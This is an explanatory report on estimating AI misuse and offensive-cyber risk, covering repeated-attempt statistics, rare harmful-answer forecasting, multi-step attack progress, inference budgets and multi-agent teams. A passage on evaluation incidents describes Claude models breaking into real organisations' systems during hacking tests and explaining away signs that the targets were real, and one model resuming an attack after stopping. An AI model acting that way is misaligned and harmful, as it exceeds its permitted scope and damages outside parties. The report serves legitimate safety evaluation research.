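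*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict the results of many attempts from a few. The method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates of all the tasks together. It also spends more of the test budget on the hardest tasks, because a task with a 25% success rate is almost as certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts as one with a 75% rate. Using 10,000 attempts in total across a benchmark, it predicted the results of 10,000 attempts *per task* much more accurately than earlier methods did. Extending a line through the early results often gives wrong predictions, because different tasks shape the start and end of the curve. The new method assumes that the model does not learn from one attempt to the next.

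When targets differ in difficulty, attempts at the same target are correlated. If the first attempt succeeds, the target is more likely to be an easy one, so the second is more likely to succeed too. Even a weak correlation can greatly lower the chance that repeated attempts at one target will succeed. If the average success rate is 0.1% and all targets are alike, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen target has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If success rates instead follow a beta distribution across targets, a correlation of 0.01 lowers this chance to 21%, and a correlation of 0.1 lowers it to 4%.

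If the attacker instead tries each of 1,000 different targets once, the chance goes back to 63%, because each new target might be an easy one. Unequal difficulty therefore protects one company from a persistent attacker much better than it protects companies in general from an attacker who will take any victim.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Moving to new targets helps less if the failures come from the model. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so they may all fail to find the same weakness.

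Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this with pairs of agents, where the first handed its work to the second. Their main experiment covered 18,000 computer-generated missions, and a program scored whether each agent kept to fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. If two agents each failed 40% of the time independently, that figure would be only 25%. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly weakened the link between the two agents' failures. Pairs of different models from different companies showed no detectable further difference from pairs of different models from the same company.

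This experiment tested one small model on following rules, so the 90% may not apply to hacking. Some of the link could also come from missions that would be hard for any agent, but difficulty can't explain all of it, because replacing the model weakened the link. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) likewise notes that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors, which can outweigh the gains from combining their answers.

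The obvious way for an attacker to avoid the blind spots that copies of a model share is to use several models. But the copies also share abilities, which may be more worrying for everyone else. If one copy can break into a widely used product, all the copies can, at every company that has it installed. Correlation therefore also makes the worst outcomes more likely.

### From a small test to a large deployment

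Developers have a similar problem with harmful answers from chatbots. A test might contain a thousand prompts, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen at the larger scale.

They relied on the fact that a prompt that a model refuses once may still work occasionally. For every prompt in a test, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which gives more information than recording one success or failure. Then they looked only at the most dangerous prompts. The top 1% of prompts indicates what to expect from 100 queries, and the top 0.001% what to expect from 100,000. Extreme values of this kind often follow a regular pattern. If *q* is the probability of a harmful answer, and each prompt gets the score

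$$\psi = -\log(-\log q)$$

then the highest score among *n* prompts rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extended it.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested four Anthropic models. When they used only 900 prompts to forecast the misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were that close. The average error for that prompt was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts missed by a very wide margin. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

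Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce a particular harmful answer. Their forecasts, based on 1,000 prompts, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance of getting the harmful answer at least once could be high even if no single prompt reliably produced it, as the formula for repeated attempts predicts.

A forecast with a 20-fold error is acceptable for a developer who would otherwise have only a list of refusals, but it is too imprecise to establish that a risk is below 1%. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand test prompts to billions of queries would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they could not test this. They also assumed that real users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, but a determined attacker changes the prompt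 after each refusal.

Applying the method to agents would be harder still. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, without generating any text. An evaluator cannot do that for an agent that works for ten hours and can succeed in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 real answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecasts remained accurate. That is at least a million answers in total, and running a long agent task that many times would be infeasible.

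Other researchers have tried to estimate the rate of rare events by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates an unsafe version of the model, counts how often it gives harmful answers, and corrects mathematically for the change. This can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By contrast, 500 harmless answers from the original model would only show that the rate was probably below 0.6%. OpenAI estimates how common unwanted behaviours are by simulating deployment, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this loses resolution when events are rare enough.

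### When a task has several steps

So far, this section has treated each attempt as a single step that succeeds or fails. Many harmful tasks have several steps, so the chance of success also depends on how much progress an attacker loses by failing at one of them. A stolen password might still work after the next step fails, so the intruder can retry that step. Or a security team might notice and change all the passwords, forcing the intruder to start over. Progress retention is the share of earlier progress that survives a failure.

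*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from October, calculates how much difference this makes. In its model, the agent must complete *k* steps in order, and each try at a step succeeds with probability *p*. The agent has *B* tries in total, each at a single step, so a complete run uses several.

If every failure erases all progress (full reset), the agent needs *k* successes in a row. Such a streak could start at about *B* different points, and each has a probability $p^k$ of working out. If the agent keeps every step it has completed (full retention), it needs only *k* successes anywhere among its *B* tries, and there are about $B^k/k!$ ways to place them. The chances of finishing are therefore approximately

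$$\text{full reset: } Bp^k \qquad\qquad \text{full retention: } \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

Both approximations work only while these values are small, and the second also needs *Bp* to be small. With four steps, a 5% success rate at each, and 1,000 tries, the chance of finishing under full reset is about 0.6%. Under full retention, the formula gives 260,000, which cannot be a probability. The agent is practically certain to finish in that case, because it can expect 50 successes and needs only four.

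The same model can also handle a single checkpoint halfway, so that a failure at step three or four sends the agent back to step three:

| What survives a failure | Chance of finishing in 1,000 tries | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | about 168,000 |
| The first two steps, once both are complete | about 69% | 840 |
| Every completed step | over 99.9% | 80 |

The agent is equally skilled in all three rows, and a test of each step would give it the same score of 5%.

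Retention also makes it much easier for extra tries to make up for lower skill. When a four-step task has a small chance of success, doubling the success rate at every step multiplies that chance by 16, however much progress a failure erases. Doubling the number of tries multiplies it by only 2 if a failure erases all progress, but by 16 if it erases none. An attacker who loses everything at each failure would therefore need 16 times as many tries to match an agent twice as good at each step, while one who keeps everything would need only twice as many.

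### Testing one step at a time

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 for tasks that agents almost never finish. Evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones and set up the situation an agent would face at the start of each one. They run the agent several times from every starting point and combine the results to estimate its chance of success on the whole task. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for a complete success.

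One of the tasks that Phuong and colleagues tested required an agent to implement a research paper. Two early versions of Google's Gemini failed all ten unassisted runs at each of four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. They made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same results to ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task at least once might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

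With full reset, the limit for keeping an attacker's chance of success below 1% is 169 tries. If all four steps have the same success rate, the highest rate compatible with forty failures is 8.8%. The probability of four successes in a row is then about 0.006%. Adding this up over 166 possible starting points gives almost 1%, and a run that starts on the 166th try ends on the 169th. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. With full retention, the limit is only 10 tries. An attacker with 11 tries could have more than a 1% chance, even though the evaluators saw forty failures and no successes.

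The calculation has to treat the forty failures as one record. An evaluator who calculated a separate upper limit for each of the four steps would get about 31% each time. Multiplying those limits gives 0.9%, which is 150 times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same problem with the rule of three in medicine, where the result becomes more pessimistic with every limit that doctors combine.

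The gap is much wider for larger campaigns. To show that an agent with a million tries has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-step task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed runs if every failure erases all progress, and 16 million if none does. Running 1,200 trials is feasible for many tasks, but running 16 million is feasible for almost none. Evaluators should therefore find out how much progress a failure would erase before deciding how many runs to do.

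Testing steps separately cannot show whether the assumptions behind these limits hold outside the test. The prepared starting points may be harder to work from than the situations agents reach on their own. Højmark et al. (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method underestimated true success rates on many real-world tasks. An agent might also skip a milestone or take a different route. It might improve as it works, and the limits hold only if experience never raises its success rate at any step above the rate in the test.

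The steps may also share a hidden cause of success. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the target runs outdated software that lets all four steps succeed, and that in the other 95% every step is impossible. Each step, tested separately on fresh targets, would succeed 5% of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing all four steps, but the true chance is 1 in 20. An evaluator who assumes independence can therefore underestimate the chance of completing a task whose steps are correlated, and can also overestimate the chance of at least one success when repeated attempts at the same target are correlated.

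### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation's systems while trying to solve a hacking exercise. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different victim. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

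The figure of 1 in 23,500 should not go into the formula for repeated attempts, though, because these incidents depended partly on how the exercises were set up. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four of the six runs were of the same exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. If the exercises had been properly sealed, there would have been no break-ins, however many times Anthropic ran them.

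Anthropic later found that its review had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as serious. It withdrew its first judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to problems with the models. After a closer reading, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

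When Anthropic rebuilt one of the faulty exercises as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour was common in that situation, but the incidents were rare because few runs put a model in it. Running many different tests revealed the behaviour because a few happened to be faulty, whereas repeating a sound test would not have revealed it.

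One model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real, and Anthropic at first took this as a hopeful sign. But when researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests, so it no longer has to wait for the situation to arise by accident.

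## What does an agent achieve when it is allowed to run longer?

The calculations about repeated attempts took the success rate per attempt as given. But that rate depends on how long the evaluators let the agent work. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to finish a task will fail every time if the test stops it at 10 million, so repeating the test a thousand times would not reveal that it can do the task.

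Evaluators limit agents' budgets to keep tests affordable and to compare models on equal terms. For years these limits made little difference because older agents lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from mistakes, so with a larger budget they mostly took longer to fail. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that the limits began to matter for hacking tasks around November 2025.

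For that study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each tested newer and older models on part of its own private set of hacking tasks, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. A run of that length produces more text than a model can read at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

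The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's runs still cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of the cost of such a study comes from running many tasks several times each.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 10 million tokens, and the five after that take another 20 million. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model has a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. A developer who saw only the 5% result might wrongly conclude that the model was below a capability threshold.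 AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

### A curve instead of a score

A capability curve shows the success rate at every budget up to some maximum. Evaluators can plot the whole curve by running the agent once with a large budget, recording when it succeeds, and working out which successes a lower limit would have cut off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this method because it compares budgets on the same run. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way if it had known its budget was smaller.

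If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study from 2026, the token budget had a large effect on time horizons, which measure the length of tasks by how long they take skilled humans. For one recent model, the 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

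AI also seemed to be improving faster when models were tested with a larger budget. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every three months, although the earlier estimate covered a longer period.

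The 14-hour figure is rough, but the evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is much stronger. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI said then that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the models succeeded too often. It kept the limit to compare models over time, while acknowledging that this understated what they could do. The later study used a statistical fit that still gives an estimate in such cases, but an estimate beyond the longest task depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

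*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the full paper on the benchmark results, published since, covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not others. A second paper, which AISI listed as forthcoming, breaks the curves down further.

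### Why the longest tasks suffer first

For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the smallest number of tokens that any agent had used to succeed. The two rose together, approximately as

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

A task that takes a person eight times as long needs about four to eight times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. With a fixed token budget, an agent gets a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out on the long ones. The evaluators then record failures on the tasks that matter most for estimating how long an agent can keep going.

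With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six hacking tasks that take experts more than eight hours. When AISI removed the token limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The rule of thumb is loose, however. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks in every run within 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the rule implies. AISI expects the relationship to shift as models improve, and has tested it only on hacking and programming. An evaluator who used the rule to set a token budget could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

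### What a success costs

Irregular suggested judging budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. When the budget is very low, the agent almost never succeeds, so cost per success is very high. Raising the budget lets more runs finish, and cost per success falls. It eventually rises again because in most of the runs still going, the agent has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

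Suppose that 30% of runs at a task succeed after between 10 and 30 million tokens, with every point in that range equally likely. The other 70% get stuck and continue until they reach the limit.

| Limit per run (tokens) | Runs that succeed | Average tokens per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0% | 10 million | no successes |
| 12 million | 3% | 12 million | about 400 million |
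| 20 million | 15% | 19 million | 128 million |
| 30 million | 30% | 27 million | 90 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 41 million | 137 million |
| 100 million | 30% | 76 million | 253 million |

Continuing a run is worthwhile as long as the next million tokens are more likely to produce a success than an average million tokens across all runs. Just before the 30-million-token mark, a run that has not yet succeeded has about a 2% chance of succeeding in the next million tokens, compared with an average of 1.1%. After that mark, the chance is zero. On their harder tasks, AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose, as expected.

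A larger token budget can be more dangerous even when it uses more tokens per success. In AISI's hypothetical case, an agent succeeds in 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Short runs would use at most 40 million tokens per success, while long runs would use at least 117 million, because the failed runs alone would use that much. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would therefore do better to use short runs and take the easy targets. Someone who wants to break into one particular company might need long runs, since short ones might never succeed there. An evaluator who stopped at the budget with the fewest tokens per success would miss what the second attacker could do.

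### One long run or ten short ones

An attacker can also spend a fixed sum on several shorter runs instead of one long one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares these options on five benchmarks, giving ten short runs the same total number of tokens as one long run. The ten short runs count as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs pull ahead |
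|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

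Splitting the budget into ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks that consist of questions, where starting over discards only the previous answer. On the other three, the agent builds up work as it goes, and splitting helped only when the total budget was large enough for each short run to make progress. Newer models benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the comparison used only twelve problems.

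The comparison did not include hacking. In an appendix to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) looked at how many tokens successful runs used on a set of security tasks. Some tasks seemed to need a minimum length of run, while others looked suited to several shorter tries. They did not compare success rates at equal cost, so this is only suggestive. If some tasks do need a minimum length, a thousand attempts shorter than that could not replace one long attempt.

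### What a small budget buys an attacker

Attackers can also spend money improving the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on one high-end AI chip, a rental that would cost less than $36. The attacker had a freely available model and no outside help. On hacking exercises written for high-school students, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% from 58%.

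Part of that gain comes from comparing several attempts with one. But the agent did better when it could learn from its failures than when it simply tried again. Pass@k, which assumes independent attempts, can therefore understate what a determined attacker would achieve. Longer runs also helped, but the returns diminished because this fairly weak model often got stuck repeating the same command.

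The gains were largest where a failed attempt left the target unchanged, as when an attacker works on their own copy of a program. A live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. Wei and colleagues treated such systems as allowing only one attempt, so the attacker had to improve the agent beforehand, which usually took more computing. They recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until they can show that the score has stopped rising.

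### Where more time helps little

On HealthBench, raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points out of 100, and every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Ten separate tries scored much higher, as the table shows, but only if somebody picks out the best answer. When models revised their medical answers without feedback, they often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

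Feedback matters because an agent that cannot tell whether it has succeeded doesn't know when to stop or change direction. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it was not. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the agent can run code to check its own work, this feedback made no significant difference. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with general-purpose agents, which often failed to choose the right answer from several candidates and often got worse results from extra computing beyond some point. Hacking is unusually favourable in this respect because an intruder normally knows at once whether a password or an exploit has worked.

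Software is harder to judge. In its first study, AISI noted that METR's results cast doubt on whether larger budgets would keep helping with all software tasks. AISI's second study found that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software benchmarks by about 25%, but many software tests already allow more than 1 million tokens. Beyond the largest budgets in common use, the gain was 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI still classified TerminalBench performance as rising for all six models, but it counts a curve as rising if a tenfold increase in budget adds just one percentage point. METR's doubt looks justified for these two benchmarks, at least with a single long run.

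Larger budgets may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that higher spending raised success on an offensive benchmark, by much more on some tasks than on others, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. This is weak evidence, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways besides which side the agent is on.

### Tests that take days

The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 computers, was AISI's main test of long attacks until models began to solve it. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. It was also the first model to complete a second test, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier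 cyber performance from just four months ago*.

METR had a similar problem with its software tasks. Before it added longer ones in November, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. If a model solved nearly all of the tasks, METR could not tell whether the model's time horizon was 20 hours or 200.

One of the longest public tests, MirrorCode from the research organisation Epoch AI, asks a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens on the test. The model made progress that earlier models could not on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

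GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's newest and hardest range, although it had nearly mastered The Last Ones. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve it, more than two and a half times as much as the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both Astra models had an easier start than AISI intended, because a configuration error let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

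GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or nearly 5 million an hour. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones would last about 21 hours, and a billion tokens would last about nine days. A month of continuous work would cost about $8,000. Many criminal groups could afford that, but a month is far longer than any of AISI's typical runs, and these results don't show whether the agent would still be making progress in the fourth week.

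### A large budget and a persistent agent

Evaluators can give an agent a large budget, but not the persistence to use it well. An agent may waste nearly all of a billion tokens. A test with a small budget may also fail to show how persistent an agent is.

How failed runs end helps to tell these cases apart. In AISI's tests on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs stopped automatically because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A larger budget would have changed few of those results. On TerminalBench, between 34% and 39% of unsuccessful runs used up all their tokens, so some of those agents might have succeeded with more.

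Token use on its own is a poor measure of persistence. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of electronic circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 35 million. GPT-6 Astra's longer runs on Zero Energy likewise do not mean it was more persistent than its successor, which finished sooner.

A capability curve that levels off can also be misleading. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview stopped improving within 100 million tokens. AISI's researchers think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had few steps left to complete. The Decoder notes that even when an agent clearly fails, the range cannot show whether the agent lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a plan over such a long attack.

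Researchers can measure persistence more directly by giving every agent the same large budget on a problem with no fixed end point and scoring its progress along the way. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) does this with 100 million tokens for each of five sessions on fourteen problems. Researchers can also compare agents with people. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites a study of a long coding contest in which agents levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving.

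Persistence also includes recovering from interruptions, which AISI's ranges hardly test. Zero Energy has automatic protection software, but no security team investigates the intrusion or shuts the agent out. In a real attack lasting weeks, the agent might have to find a new way in several times. Its success would then depend on how much of its earlier progress survived.

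## What can many agents do together that one cannot?

A group of agents can do more than a single agent in three ways. The agents can make more attempts in total, even if they never communicate. They can each do part of a larger job. They can also share their findings, so that when one agent's run ends, another can continue from where it stopped.

Extra tries raise the chance of at least one success, by the formula for repeated attempts. Division of labour mainly saves time. If a job would take one agent *T* hours, a share *s* of it has to happen in sequence, and *N* agents split the rest evenly, the number of hours the group needs is

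$$T\left(s+\frac{1-s}{N}\right)$$

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra agents can speed it up. If a tenth of a job that takes one agent 100 hours has to happen in sequence, a hundred agents need about 11 hours and a thousand still need about 10. Finishing in 11 hours could be decisive for an attacker who has to act before the victim repairs a flaw, but the total amount of work stays the same.

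Agents that share findings can reduce the total work a task takes. Suppose a task has three steps, an agent has a 10% chance of success at each, and its first failure ends its run. One run in a thousand completes the task, so isolated agents would need an average of 1,000 runs. If each new agent instead starts from the furthest point any earlier agent reached, the group needs an average of only 28 runs, because about 27 fail before one completes the third step. A test of single runs from the beginning would show a 0.1% success rate whether or not the agents could share findings.

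Communication can therefore give a group the same advantage that a single attacker gets from keeping all its progress. But the shared findings have to be correct and apply to the other agents' targets. A password stolen from one company usually won't help an agent attacking another, and a false finding can mislead every agent that relies on it.

### Teams and single agents at equal cost

Most of a team's advantage over a single agent disappears when the single agent gets as much computing as the whole team, although Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* notes that developers often assume more agents are better. A fair comparison has to match the computing because teams use more of it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

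*PACE* (2026) pools hundreds of comparisons between teams of agents and single agents from earlier studies. Teams scored about 3 percentage points lower on average than a single agent that answered once, and beat it in 37% of 358 comparisons. One study supplied half of those comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 1 point when every study counts equally. Teams scored 5 points lower than a single agent that could sample several answers, and beat it only 24% of the time. In the 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of reasoning, teams scored about 1 point lower.

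Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason. Let *A* be the correct answer, *C* everything that the team has read, and *M* the messages that reach the agent giving the final answer. The other agents produce those messages from *C*, so

$$I(A;M) \le I(A;C)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that reads all of *C*, and uses it perfectly, should therefore do at least as well with the same number of tokens.

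Real agents don't use long material perfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly or when more computing is available. They tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts. According to *PACE*, teams in these experiments led by nearly 8 points when each side had only 100 tokens for reasoning, which cut the single agent off before it finished reasoning. The single agent led from 500 tokens upward.

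*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with specialised roles. When both made the same number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher than the single agent, a difference well within the range of chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only matched the single agent.

But teams of agents sometimes do slightly better than a single model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares teams with a single model that answers repeatedly and takes a majority vote. On a set of exam questions, agents that debated their answers scored 1.3 points higher with a similar amount of compute. A system that combined answers from several models scored 2.7 points higher.

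How well one agent does alone may be the best predictor of whether a team will help. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. They identified a level of single-agent performance above which extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of further tests on two programming benchmarks. They present it as a practical rule rather than a universal law, and their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

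If Kim and colleagues' rule also holds for harmful tasks, teamwork is most likely to help where a single agent performs badly. A low score for one agent would then be weak evidence about what a group can do. But none of the six benchmarks they used shows that this is true of a real attack.

The type of task matters too. *PACE* cites a study in which teams did better on financial research, which splits easily into parallel searches, and worse on software and planning tasks whose steps depend on each other. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with mathematical proofs of correctness, agents divided each proof into smaller goals and shared their progress. The test compared giving all the extra computing to one system with splitting it between two separate copies. For agents that shared their progress, a single group was the better choice until the budget reached around 1,200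 model calls. For agents that worked step by step without dividing the proof, a second copy became worthwhile after only about 22 calls.

Equal-cost comparisons measure efficiency, but an attacker may care more about speed. A team that uses three times as many tokens and finishes in a tenth of the time would look worse in such a comparison, even if only the team could finish before the victim noticed. Long attacks also produce far more material than an exam question, so a single agent is more likely to use it poorly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens.

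### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic tested coordination on a task closer to a real attack in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In the test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual computer, and all of them could use a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, a second group of agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview.

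| | Agents with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 5 | 3.2 |

The raw totals greatly exaggerate the benefit of communication. The agents with a forum used four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, it judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The table still shows a difference, but its figure for the forum agents includes all their tokens, even those spent outside the core code. This was also only one experiment, and the two groups differed in other ways besides whether they could communicate.

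A cleaner test would also let the isolated agents choose where to look. They might do badly, because copies of a model tend to make similar choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their versions of a project the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could communicate. Isolated agents that chose for themselves might all search the same files, in which case a forum would mainly help by preventing duplication.

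The group of agents with a forum found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, with only 12 in common. Anthropic interprets the small overlap as a sign that the two methods complement each other. But those 12 flaws are more than half of what the separate agents found and under 5% of what the group found. The group also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and its members built their own tools and specialised. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search, but the results for the core code don't yet show this.

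Skill mattered a great deal as well. A coordinating group built on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 41 flaws.

### Getting in each other's way

Agents searching for flaws don't depend on each other's work, so if one misses a flaw, another can still find the next. To test agents on a project whose parts depend on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were poor. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by leaving each other's files alone. Only Claude Sonnet 5 worked extensively on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

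Dividing information among agents can also lead them to the wrong conclusion. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined, showed which option was right. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

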